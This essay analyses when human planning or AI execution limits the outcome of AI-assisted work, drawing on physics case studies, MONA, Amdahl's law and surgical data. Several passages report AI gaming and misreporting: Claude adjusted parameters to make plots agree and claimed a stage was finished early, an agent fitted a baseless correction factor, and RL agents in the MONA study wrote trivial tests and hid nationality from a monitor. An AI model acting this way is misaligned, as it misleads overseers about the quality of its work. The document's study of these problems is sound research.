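# Planning-bound and execution-bound work when humans direct AI

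## Human planners and short-horizon AI workers

When people use AI systems for long pieces of work, a person often decides what the work should achieve and how to go about it, and the AI system does the individual tasks, such as writing a function, running a simulation or checking a formula. The result can be poor because the person chose the wrong thing to attempt or because the system did its tasks badly. Which cause matters more depends on the kind of work. This is relevant to AI safety because some researchers want to keep AI systems on short tasks and leave the longer aims to humans.

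Here, the *goal* is the result the whole effort is meant to produce. The *plan* is the choice of what to attempt, how, in what order, and what counts as done. A *subgoal* is a part of the plan handed over as a task that someone can judge on its own, and *execution* means carrying out a subgoal. The *planner*, usually a human, chooses the plan and sets the subgoals, and the *worker*, usually an AI system, executes them. Work is *planning-bound* if a better planner would improve the outcome more than a better worker would, and *execution-bound* if a better worker would improve it more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction between planning and execution in coding sessions with Claude, the company's AI model, where people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

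### One calculation, from goal to finished paper

In December 2025 Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physics professor, set out to have Claude do real theoretical physics. When an electron and a positron collide, a number called the C-parameter describes the shape of the debris. Physicists have measured its distribution very precisely, but the standard approximations break down at one kink in the curve, the Sudakov shoulder. Schwartz wanted Claude to make a correct prediction at the kink and write it up as a publishable paper. He allowed himself only text prompts, so he edited no files and pasted in none of his own calculations.

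Schwartz first asked for the whole paper in one prompt, and every leading model failed. So he asked Claude, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 what tasks the project required and in what order, had the models merge their answers, and had Claude break the result into 102 tasks in seven stages. The models therefore did part of the planning, but Schwartz picked the problem, asked for the plan, adopted it, and decided whether each task was finished.

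Claude executed the first pass through the seven stages in about two and a half hours. It took the tasks one by one, wrote up each in a separate file, and read its own earlier summaries before going on. At one point it announced that it was ready for the second stage when seven of the first stage's fourteen tasks were still undone, and Schwartz sent it back. By the end of the third day there was a professional-looking twenty-page draft with equations, plots and references.

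When Schwartz read it, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots agree. In one figure, Claude had dropped a source of uncertainty that it judged too large and then smoothed the curve. A worse error came near the beginning, where Claude had copied a formula from a different physical system without changing it. The formula was wrong, and all the later results depended on it. Schwartz did not notice this right away either, and he needed hours to confirm it. He fixed it with one short prompt that named the faulty part and told Claude to derive it again from scratch. He also had to tell Claude which standard checks to run, and Claude then did each in about five minutes.

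The project took two weeks. Schwartz estimates that it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a second-year graduate student. These are his own guesses about a single project. He had chosen a problem with a well-defined endpoint that he was confident he could solve himself, so the planning was about as easy as research planning gets. He thinks the models lack taste, a sense of which approaches are worth pursuing before trying them. More broadly, *research taste* is skill in choosing problems and experiments and in drawing conclusions from results.

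### One person's subgoal is the goal of the level below

Whether the wrong formula was a planning error or an execution error depends on which goal one considers. For Schwartz, the formula was a subgoal, and Claude executed it badly. Within that subgoal, getting the formula was the goal, and Claude's plan, to start from a known result for another system, was bad. At a higher level, the finished paper is a small part of the effort to understand the strong nuclear force, and somebody deciding where that field should go next might call Schwartz's choice of problem a matter of execution.

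*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a second physics project, in which Nguyen spent twelve working days supervising Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as it built a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. The agent could test its output against an established program that already did the same calculation. Nguyen set the goal, the tests and the rules, and left the choice of architecture to the agent. The agent had found two routes through the established program's code and took the simpler one, which treats a certain damping effect as equal in all directions.

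That assumption is false for six of the nine curves the program had to produce. The agent then spent 33 of the project's 57 sessions adjusting coefficients inside an architecture that could not represent the physics. Errors on the six curves ran from 8% to 86%, and each fix that improved one made another worse. When Nguyen asked the agent in general terms to reconsider the architecture, it reaffirmed its design. Progress came only after Nguyen supplied the missing idea, that the damping depends on direction, and proposed a redesign. The agent implemented the redesign in one session, and the errors fell to between 1% and 2%, with four of the six curves already under 1%.

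So the agent was Nguyen's worker but also the planner for the code, and it worked coherently for 33 sessions on a bad plan of its own. Saying that "the human sets the subgoals" is therefore incomplete without saying at what level of detail. This is a single case without a control, and Nguyen grants that a different agent, made to search all of the established program's code, might have found the right route unprompted.

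### Why some researchers want the worker's horizon kept short

Schwartz gave Claude small tasks because models lose their way in large ones. A separate argument for small tasks would apply even if models never lost their way.

A *short-horizon AI worker*, which researchers also call *myopic*, is a system trained or deployed to do well on its present task, with no aim beyond it. Training a system on the final result of a long project reinforces whatever raised the final score, including early steps whose purpose nobody noticed, such as weakening a check that later work would otherwise have failed. Rewarding a system only for its present task does not reinforce such preparation, so the system is less likely to acquire aims that extend beyond the task. Its output also arrives soon, so a person can inspect it before anything else depends on it.

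K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave an early and detailed version of the proposal. Drexler described a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, whereas writers on advanced AI had mostly pictured a single agent that pursues an objective in the world. His model case is translation, where the system receives a text and the episode ends once it outputs the translation. Even if a translation system drew on vast knowledge of history and psychology, there would be little point in describing it as an agent with preferences about the future.

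Drexler then extended this to work that looks much less bounded. He argued that nobody would need to hand over cancer research as one task, in reply to the worry that a system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap test subjects. The research consists of developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems and allocating money, and different systems could do these while physicians, regulators and patients oversee them. Engineering design divides up similarly, into finding out what the client wants, turning it into a specification, and generating and testing candidates. Human oversight is then "a source of value", since finding out what people want is part of design.

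The obvious objection is that if AI systems come to make better decisions than people, organisations that let them decide should outcompete those that do not. Drexler accepts this where speed is critical, as in missile defence or financial trading. He thinks the pressure is weak for strategy, because there is time to deliberate and a system able to make excellent decisions could instead suggest excellent options. To prevent an AI adviser from manipulating the person choosing, he proposes that developers optimise its advice for how well things would go *if* the client followed it. This objective does not reward persuasion, because it ignores how likely the client is to follow the advice. He admits that a market might still favour advisers whose advice is appealing over those whose advice is good. His case rests on reasoning about how tasks divide, not on experiments, and it assumes that a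 human can recognise the excellent option among those suggested. Barak and Edelman make a related distinction between short-term and long-term AI in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, turned the short horizon into a training method. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method changes reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. In situation $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a_i$ that maximises

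$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big],$$

which is the reward now plus the expected reward from all later steps, where the factor $\gamma$ can make distant steps count for less. MONA removes the sum and maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the job. The overseer can be a person, a prediction market or another model, but must not score the action by its actual outcome. An agent trained this way can still learn to take a step that helps much later, but it relies on the overseer to see in advance why the step should help.

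In one experiment, an agent built on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. With the same rewards at each step, the MONA agent scored lower on the measured reward but higher on a separate set of good tests. In a second experiment, an agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, and a monitor looking for it missed it. The MONA agent did not do this, except when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the loan decision that a frozen copy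 of the model then made. Both tasks had only two steps, so the results support the mechanism but provide little evidence about projects that last for months.

MONA also leaves several problems unsolved. It removes an incentive that training would otherwise create, but a system might still pursue long-range aims it picked up some other way. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the approver about the current step. Nor does MONA prevent cheating within a single step, and short tasks don't prevent it in ordinary use either. When Nguyen's agent was trying to get the last two curves to pass, it fitted a correction factor of 0.27 that brought every error below 1%. The factor had no basis in the theory and would have given wrong predictions for any other set of cosmological parameters. Nguyen caught it in the same session by asking where it came from. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers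 to make each step no larger than the largest unit they can evaluate accurately. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, preferring better monitoring, and presented it as preparation for far more capable systems.

### The price

Farquhar and colleagues held back because the risks from the systems of that time were limited and MONA may reduce performance. Its restriction blocks good plans that nobody understands along with harmful ones. Their example comes from Go. In the second game of its match against the grandmaster Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move was one that top players took for a blunder and later understood to be brilliant. A human approver would have scored the move badly beforehand, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned to play it.

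This drawback also exists outside MONA. Whenever a human sets the subgoals, the result can be no better than the planner's choices allow. If the Sudakov shoulder had been a dull problem, Claude would have helped Schwartz write a dull paper in two weeks. The same limit applies when a machine does the planning at some level. In Nguyen's project, a faster agent would only have gone through the useless coefficient adjustments sooner.

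The ceiling that a human planner sets on performance depends on what the human has to contribute. Under the strictest form of approval that Farquhar and colleagues consider, the overseer approves only steps that would help the overseer finish the job personally. They expect a looser form to be right in many cases, where the overseer judges how useful a step is without being able to complete the plan. They reason that evaluating plans is easier than making and executing them. Drexler's menu of options relies on the same asymmetry. The planner then only has to recognise a good plan, which helps when the plan's merits are visible before anyone tries it, as they were not with AlphaGo's move 37.

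Some work loses almost nothing when a human chooses the subgoals and an AI system only carries them out. In translating a letter, for example, the task as handed over is nearly the whole goal, and a better translator produces a better translation. Deciding which calculation to spend the next two weeks on, however, is nearly all planning. Most work that people would like to give to AI systems lies somewhere between these examples, and the question is which kinds lose most under this arrangement.

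## How to tell whether planning or execution limits an outcome

Comparing kinds of work requires some measure of what the planner and the worker each contribute. Let $V(p,e)$ be the value of an outcome, where $p$ is the quality of the plan and $e$ the quality of the execution. Value means whatever the goal calls for, such as revenue, cured patients or a paper's worth to its field. A project now has a planner and a worker of quality $p_0$ and $e_0$, and could get better ones of quality $p_1$ and $e_1$. The *swap comparison* consists of replacing the planner while keeping the worker, and then replacing the worker while keeping the planner. In this notation, work is planning-bound if

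$$V(p_1,e_0)>V(p_0,e_1)$$

and execution-bound if the inequality runs the other way.

### An invented example

Suppose one team is building a pumping station to a standard design and another is looking for a cheaper battery material. The table gives the value of each result in points. The two columns use different scales, so values can be compared only within a column.

| | Engineering job | Research project |
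|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, ordinary worker | 60 | 10 |
| Better planner, ordinary worker | 66 | 30 |
| Ordinary planner, better worker | 90 | 13 |
| Better planner, better worker | 99 | 39 |

The engineering job is execution-bound, since 90 is more than 66, and the research project is planning-bound, since 30 is more than 13. It is harder to say by how much. Subtracting gives an answer that depends on the order of the changes: in the research project, the better planner adds 20 points alongside an ordinary worker but 26 alongside a better one. In ratios the order makes no difference. The better planner triples the result either way, and the better worker multiplies it by 1.3 either way. Logarithms turn these factors into amounts that add up, so planning's share of the total possible gain is

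$$\frac{\ln(66/60)}{\ln(99/60)}\approx 0.19 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\ln(30/10)}{\ln(39/10)}\approx 0.81,$$

or about 19% for the engineering job and 81% for the research project. The split is this clean only because the invented effects multiply exactly. In real work a good planner and a good worker may achieve more together than the product of their separate effects, or less, and that remainder belongs to the pair.

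Few organisations would run the same project four times with different people, but doing so with AI agents is cheap, because one model can write the plan and another can carry it out. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined weaker and stronger models from the same family in these two roles on 84 office tasks, such as changing a rent payment or finding a restaurant. A weak planner lowered the results more than a weak worker did. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested machine-learning research, varied only who designed the experiments and used the same coding agent to run them.

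### Time spent and value added

People who manage projects often want to know what everyone is waiting for, rather than what limits the outcome. Suppose a job takes 8 hours of planning and 32 hours of execution. If an AI worker does the execution ten times faster, execution takes 3.2 hours and the whole job takes 11.2. Planning's share of the time rises from 20% to 71%.

The arithmetic comes from computing. Amdahl (1967), then a computer designer at IBM, was arguing against machines that gain speed by having many processors work side by side. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary use went on housekeeping, that is, on managing data, and that this part seemed to run only in sequence. Even if engineers halved it or did somewhat better, he reckoned, the housekeeping alone would hold the whole machine to five to seven times the sequential speed, however many processors they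 added. His paper contained no equation. The formula that now goes by the name of *Amdahl's law* is

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/N},$$

where $s$ is the share of the original time that the improvement does not touch and $N$ is how many times faster the rest becomes. For the 40-hour job, $s$ is 0.2 and $N$ is 10, so the speed-up is about 3.6. With an infinitely fast worker it would be $1/s$, or 5, because the 8 hours of planning remain.

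In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) objected that people don't buy a bigger computer to run the same problem. At Sandia National Laboratories, he ran three physics programs with sequential shares between 0.4% and 0.8% on a machine with 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula would allow speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but Gustafson measured more than 1,000 because he enlarged each problem to suit the machine and the sequential part hardly grew.

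The same reply applies to a planner with a fast AI worker. In a 40-hour week, eight hours of planning and 32 hours of execution at ten times the old speed cover work that used to take 328 hours, or 8.2 times as much. But this holds only if a job ten times as large needs no more planning. Physics simulations can meet this condition because they grow by adding grid points, which nobody has to think about individually. If every new piece of the job requires its own decisions, the planning hours grow with the job and Amdahl's limit applies again. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) takes this more pessimistic view of AI-assisted work, treating the novel part of a task as Amdahl's sequential share.

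The discussion so far concerns only time, but planning or execution can take a large share of the time and add only a small share of the value. The 8 hours of planning for the pumping station might be spent booking a crane and agreeing delivery dates. That work is necessary, but any competent person would produce much the same schedule. A faster planner would therefore save time, but a better one would hardly improve the station.

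In a test reported in *IPIGuard* (2025), a paper on protecting AI agents from malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first did both the planning and the execution. When the stronger o4-mini took over the planning and Qwen kept doing the execution, success on ordinary tasks rose from 35% to 52%, even though planning typically accounted for only about a fifth of the text that the models processed. Time sheets and computing bills are therefore poor evidence of which role limits the quality of a result.

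### When better execution makes planning the limit

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) offers a useful model of quality, in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the product. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components but exploded because a launch in cold weather made one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunction. Kremer defines a worker's quality $q$ as the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, after that worker has done the task. A $q$ of 0.95 could describe someone who ruins the product one time in twenty, or someone who always takes 5% off its value. Multiplying the $q$ values for all the tasks gives the share of the maximum value that the finished product keeps on average.

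If planning counts as one task and execution as another, the model reduces to

$$V=B\,p\,e,$$

where $B$ is the value of perfect work and $p$ and $e$ lie between 0 and 1. Improving the plan by a small amount $\delta$ adds $B\delta e$, and improving the execution by the same amount adds $B\delta p$. Planning is therefore the better place to improve whenever $e$ is larger than $p$. The weaker of the two is the limit, and as the worker improves past the planner, planning becomes the limit even though the planner has got no worse.

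When a job has many subgoals, a modest improvement in the worker's reliability, of the sort that one model generation might bring, can turn it from execution-bound to planning-bound. Suppose a plan keeps 70% of the possible value and divides the work into 20 subgoals, all of which must succeed. If the worker succeeds at each one 95% of the time, then $e=0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36, and the effort delivers 25% of the possible value. A perfect planner would raise that to 36% and a perfect worker to 70%, so the job is heavily execution-bound. If the worker succeeds 99% of the time, $e$ is 0.82 and the effort delivers 57%. A perfect planner would raise that to 82% and a perfect worker only to 70%, so the job is planning-bound. The crossover comes at a success rate of about 98.2% per subgoal.

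The ceiling on $e$ causes this. The invented research project had no ceiling, and the better planner tripled its result no matter who executed the plan. If the effects of planning and execution multiply and execution can improve without limit, better execution increases the number of points that good planning adds but doesn't change its percentage effect.

Planning can become the limit without a ceiling too, if good execution makes up for bad planning less easily than multiplication allows. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is low when one input is a poor replacement for another. It is 1 when inputs multiply. A simple case with an elasticity of one half is

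$$V=\frac{2}{1/p+1/e}.$$

When $p$ and $e$ are both 1, $V$ is 1, and a 1% improvement in either adds about 0.5% to $V$. If execution then becomes nine times better, $V$ rises only to 1.8, and it can never reach 2 unless the plan improves. At that point, a 1% better plan adds about 0.9% to $V$, while 1% better execution adds about 0.1%. Amdahl's formula has the same form, with speeds in place of qualities.

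Which case applies to planning and execution is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs by field. Models of AI automation usually set the elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1. *GATE* (2025) does this for the whole economy, and in its model the tasks that machines cannot yet do become a stronger bottleneck as the elasticity falls. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does the same for AI research tasks. In both, this is an assumption about tasks in general, so neither provides evidence about planning in particular.

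Automation may also improve the planning itself. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) presents a model in which task qualities multiply, as in Kremer's, but one person divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. When a machine takes over some tasks, the person has more time for the others and does them better. A planner who no longer has to write the code could spend some of the 32 hours saved thinking about what to build. If more thinking improves the plan, this pushes the crossover further away.

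### Surgery with one plan and many pairs of hands

In real work, the plan rarely stays the same while the execution varies, but it nearly does in laparoscopic gastric bypass, a common weight-loss operation. The surgeon works through small incisions to make the stomach smaller and reroute the gut. For *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013) asked 20 surgeons in Michigan to each submit one representative video of themselves performing the operation. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know whom they were watching, rated the technical skill in each video from 1 to 5, and the average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. The researchers then compared the ratings with the records of 10,343 patients, adjusting for how risky each patient's case was.

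In figures reprinted by the health-policy blog The Incidental Economist, 14.5% of patients had complications under the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons, compared with 5.2% under the highest-rated quarter, and 0.26% died, compared with 0.05%. The lowest-rated surgeons took 137 minutes on average, compared with 98 for the highest-rated, and their patients more often needed a second operation (3.4% vs. 1.6%) or went back into hospital (6.3% vs. 2.7%).

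Each quarter had only five surgeons, and nobody assigned patients to them at random. *The Impact of Hospital Volume on Bariatric Surgery Safety* notes that the less skilled surgeons did about 53 bypasses a year and the more skilled about 157, so experienced teams and well-organised hospitals may explain part of the difference. Even so, a nearly threefold gap in complications among surgeons doing the same procedure suggests that execution matters a great deal there.

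The study by Birkmeyer and colleagues does not quite establish that bypass surgery is execution-bound in the sense defined above, because it compared surgeons and never replaced the plan. In *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), a letter to the journal that published the study, Dlouhy, Rao and colleagues wrote that the technique for this operation is fairly standard and that the finding may not hold for operations that surgeons approach in different ways. The pattern can fail even for a closely related procedure. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* reports that when surgeons with these bypass ratings performed sleeve gastrectomy, which removes part of the stomach without rerouting the gut, complication rates were 5.7% for the top group, 6.4% for the middle and 5.5% for the bottom.

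The answer also depends on the goal. Patients have this operation to lose weight. In *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery*, Scally, Varban and colleagues (2016) followed 3,631 patients of 20 surgeons for a year. Patients of the top-rated quarter of surgeons lost 67.2% of their excess weight and patients of the bottom-rated quarter lost 68.5%, a difference well within chance. Sleep apnoea and high blood pressure cleared up about equally often in both groups, and diabetes cleared up slightly more often under the lower-rated surgeons. So the surgeon's skill seems to matter a lot for avoiding complications but hardly at all for weight loss. Weight loss may depend instead on the choice of operation or something about the patient, but Scally and colleagues could not tell, and they had not examined differences in technique.

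### Problems with the comparison

All the surgeons did the same operation, so the choice of operation explains none of the variation in their complication rates, but this doesn't show that the choice is unimportant. Variation in results can hide the importance of planning wherever the planners are about equally good. If twenty laboratories like the one in the invented research project all had ordinary planners but workers of different quality, their results would range from 10 to 13. A statistician would attribute all the variation to execution, even though a better planner would have raised any laboratory's result to 30 or more. Adding a few very poor planners to the sample would make planning look decisive, though the work would be the same.

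The swap comparison avoids this only if whoever makes it specifies the replacements. "A better planner" could mean someone slightly more experienced or the best person in the world, and a large improvement in one role will beat a small improvement in the other in almost any job. A fair version might move both roles from the middle to the top tenth of the candidates an organisation could get, or spend the same amount of money on improving each. The result applies only to those candidates, so it can change when a new AI model comes out.

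Comparing successful organisations with unsuccessful ones doesn't show whether planning or execution limits the outcome, because both the planners and the workers tend to differ. In Kremer's model, firms with skilled people in every other job gain most from one more skilled person, so they offer the highest pay, and good planners end up working with good workers. He offered this as one reason why secretaries earn more at investment banks than at local law offices.

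A harder problem is that $V(p,e)$ represents the quality of a plan as a single number, but a good plan for one worker may be a bad plan for another. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of three AI models on 158 web tasks that agents without a separate plan had always failed. One model wrote a plan from the task and a screenshot, and the other tried to carry it out in a browser. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each pair solved at least once in five attempts when the plan was an ordinary list of subgoals.

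| Planner | Worker: GPT 4.1-mini | Worker: Qwen 2.5-VL | Worker: Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1-mini | 5.1 | 5.1 | 10.7 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 5.4 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 3.2 | 5.7 |

Gemini was the best planner when GPT did the work and the worst when Gemini did the work itself. The form of the plan also mattered. GPT tended to do well with plans in prose, and Qwen with checklists. Some of these differences are probably luck, since 5.7% is only nine tasks and 10.7% is seventeen. But *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) also found that the most effective way of planning can differ between models on the same tasks.

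Averaged over the partners in the table, the success rate ranged from 3.6% to 8.4% depending on the worker, but only from 5.3% to 7.0% depending on the planner. This suggests that these tasks are execution-bound, whereas Dong and colleagues found that the planner mattered more. The results probably differ because Zambrano and colleagues' planner only wrote one plan at the start, while Dong and colleagues' planner could check the results after each step and plan again, which gave it more chances to help or do damage.

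The best fix is to let $p$ stand for the skill of the planner, who may write a different plan for each worker. Knowing what the worker can do then counts as part of planning well. The drawback is that a better worker can now raise the value of the outcome by changing what the planner attempts. A calculation that would take Schwartz months alone may be worth starting if Claude can finish it in two weeks, and it is unclear whether to credit the resulting paper to the choice of calculation or to the speed that made the choice sensible. When deciding what to improve next, it makes sense to let the planner adapt and count the whole gain. When finding out why a finished project went badly, it makes more sense to hold the actual plan fixed and ask whether a better worker could have rescued the project.

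## How a subgoal set by a human loses value

Suppose a company is moving to new accounting software, and a manager asks an AI system to write a program that copies the customer records out of the old database. The program may work and still be worth little. The plan may have been poor because the company could have bought a converter for less. The system may have dropped a field that the tax reports will need next month. Or the plan may have made sense on Monday, but on Tuesday the system found that half the records were duplicates, and the manager did not look again until Friday. Separating planning from execution need not do much harm in itself. Jaffe and Sherburn found no evidence that models were less skilled at designing experiments when a separate agent wrote the code.

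### Leaving a room by the wrong door

Damage to later steps can be described precisely in *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, where a program learns a large task as a set of smaller ones. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000), a programmer divides the task into subtasks and specifies when each one ends and how good each possible ending is. The program then learns a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every situation.

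A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the highest total reward of all the policies that fit the programmer's division of the task. It is *recursively optimal* if the policy for each subtask is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of any smaller subtasks inside it. Dietterich's method, MAXQ, finds a recursively optimal policy, which can earn less total reward than a hierarchically optimal one because the whole task sometimes goes best when one subtask goes badly by its own standard. Dietterich accepted this because the program can then learn a subtask without knowing what comes after it, and can reuse it elsewhere.

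Suppose a worker in a room must reach a goal outside. Door A is 2 steps away, and the goal is 10 steps beyond it. Door B is 4 steps away, and the goal is 3 steps beyond it. If the planner's subgoal is just "leave the room", both doors count equally, so the worker takes door A because it is nearer and reaches the goal in 12 steps. Going through door B would have taken 7. The worker's policy is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. A more skilled worker would not help, since it would take door A too.

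Dietterich's fix, which he illustrated with a similar maze, is to give each ending a value that reflects the work remaining after it. If the planner sets a penalty of 10 points for leaving by door A and 3 for door B, the worker's totals are 12 and 7, so it takes door B. To set these penalties, the planner has to know roughly how far each door is from the goal, which means working out the later part of the route before handing over the first part.

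A rough guess is enough for this worker. Door B is 2 steps further away, so the worker chooses it as long as the planner estimates its advantage beyond the door at more than 2 steps. The true advantage is 7. A second worker with the same subgoal stands at door A, 6 steps from door B. Door B is still better for this worker, taking 9 steps instead of 10, but a planner who guessed an advantage of 5 would send the worker through door A. The planner's values must be more exact when a subgoal has to cover more situations.

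Dietterich describes Dean and Lin's earlier method for learning the values. The program starts with guesses, solves the whole problem, uses the result to correct the guesses, and repeats. This reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but it isn't always faster than solving the problem without dividing it. A human planner using this method would have to run the project several times.

Another fix is to tell the worker where the goal is. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes that MAXQ permits this, because the programmer can add the relevant facts to a subtask's description. The worker can then compare the routes itself. But it then chooses a door based on what happens after its task ends, which people who want short-horizon workers are trying to prevent. Assigning values to the doors instead keeps the worker's horizon short and leaves the forecasting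 to the planner. The approval score in MONA serves the same purpose as these values, so the overseer needs the same knowledge as the planner.

People can also easily define the end of a subgoal wrongly. In Dietterich's maze, a robot has to get from the left room to a goal in the right room. He imagined a programmer defining the right room's subtask as finished when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. This definition looks natural and resembles the one for the left room. But from most positions in the right room, a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot walks back into the left room, whose subtask sends it to the right again. The robot repeats this loop forever, even though it completes every subtask. Counting only the goal as a success fixes the problem, but Dietterich warned that such mistakes can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

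### When the plan itself is poor

The best policy that fits a given division of the task may still be worse than the best policy overall. Suppose the room also has a window 1 step away, with 4 steps remaining after it, but the planner's instructions mention only doors. The shortest trip, through the window, takes 5 steps. The worker who goes through door A takes 12, wasting 7. Five of these come from how the worker fulfilled the subgoal, and better values for the doors would save them. The other 2 come from the plan, and saving them requires reconsidering which exits to allow.

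A learner that must consider every sequence of actions may take far too long, so it helps to restrict its options. A human who sets subgoals for an AI system restricts its options for the same reason, and sometimes for safety. How much the restriction worsens the result depends on which options the human left out.

A poor plan does most damage when the worker follows it for a long time or does something that nobody can undo. A simple formula is

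$$\text{expected loss}=q\,(cT+U),$$

where $q$ is the chance that the subgoal is wrong, $c$ is the cost of each period spent on it, $T$ is the number of periods before someone corrects it, and $U$ is the damage that remains after the correction.

In a reversible case, a manager has an AI worker build a sales dashboard, and there is a 30% chance that the sales staff will not want it. The work costs \$400 a day, the manager shows the dashboard to the staff after four days, and deleting it costs nothing. The expected loss is 0.3 × (400 × 4 + 0), or \$480.

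In the irreversible case, a laboratory has one piece of a rare meteorite, worth \$100,000 for further research, and the planner orders a test that dissolves it. The planner puts the chance that this is the wrong test at 5%. The work again costs \$400 a day, and the planner would notice a mistake after one day. The expected loss is 0.05 × (400 × 1 + 100,000), or \$5,020. This is more than ten times the expected loss in the reversible case, even though the planner is less likely to be wrong and would notice sooner.

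The two cases also need different precautions. Noticing mistakes in half the time would save \$240 on the dashboard but only \$10 on the meteorite. A second opinion beforehand that halved the chance of a mistake would save \$240 on the dashboard and \$2,510 on the meteorite. So a planner can choose quickly and check often when the worker's actions are reversible, but has to check before an irreversible step. Checking first is more urgent with a faster worker, because it reaches the irreversible step sooner.

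A reversible mistake can still waste a lot of time if nobody recognises it. In Nguyen's project on galaxies, the agent could have rewritten its code at any time, so $U$ was close to zero, but $T$ was 33 sessions.

### Errors at the first step

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, published in early February 2026, Wang, Wu and colleagues tested how soon agents make mistakes and how often they recover. The agents answered questions by moving along links in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. Each question came with a part of the graph that contained at least one route to the answer, so the agents did not fail for lack of information.

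Wang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the next link. A single-step agent took the link that looked best at that moment. Beam search kept the eight partial routes whose links had the highest total score so far. Lookahead simulated two steps before choosing. FLARE, their own method, simulated many continuations of up to three steps, judged each continuation as a whole, moved one step, then repeated the process from there.

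The researchers also looked for *traps* at the first step. A trap was a link that scored among the best but led to a much longer route or made the answer unreachable, when another link would have led to the answer. The table shows averages over three sets of questions.

| | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap first | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
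| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

The methods performed equally well when Wang and colleagues forced every agent to start with a correct link, and all of them failed when the first link was a trap. The first result is more informative because a trap that cuts off the answer guarantees failure whatever the agent does next. The recovery rates are also hard to compare, since each method made its own mistakes. An agent that looked ahead may have recovered more often partly because its mistakes were less serious. The average first error came at step 1.6, which is less striking given that many of the questions needed only one to four links.

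Still, the single-step agent could reconsider after every link but almost never corrected its mistake, because it judged each link by the same short-sighted score that had misled it before. Beam search kept more routes open, but it chose them by adding up short-sighted scores, and it fell into more traps than the single-step agent. In the formula, $T$ is the time until someone corrects the mistake, which can be much longer than the time until someone next looks at the work.

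Adding lookahead to a small model improved accuracy about as much as switching to a much larger model, or more. In one agent framework, Llama 3.1 8B answered 46.9% of the harder questions when it chose links one at a time. Replacing it with GPT-4o raised this to 58.2%, and keeping the small model but adding FLARE raised it to 58.1%. On an easier set, the small model's 73.8% rose to 78.3% with GPT-4o and 85.6% with FLARE. The same model proposed the links and judged the routes, and FLARE used more computation, so this is not a clean swap comparison. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may fall into fewer traps.

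Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores through text commands and some plausible actions make the chore impossible to finish. On 200 tasks, an agent that reasoned one step at a time succeeded 61.3% of the time. It succeeded 73.5% of the time when it searched ahead and then committed to a whole sequence of actions, and 77.8% with FLARE, which planned again after each action. Most of the improvement came from looking ahead, and the gap between the last two figures is only about nine tasks and could be luck.

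These agents chose their own next steps without subgoals from a human. But a short-horizon worker resembles the single-step agent, since it also picks whatever looks best for the current task. If a human planner is supposed to look ahead, the human has to see the traps before the first step.

### How often to look at the plan again

A subgoal can also become outdated through no fault of the planner. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) calls this *plan drift*, where a plan becomes less useful as the agent acts and its surroundings change. The loss depends on how long the worker keeps pursuing the subgoal after new information makes it outdated. The planner can shorten this delay by reviewing the plan more often, but each review takes effort.

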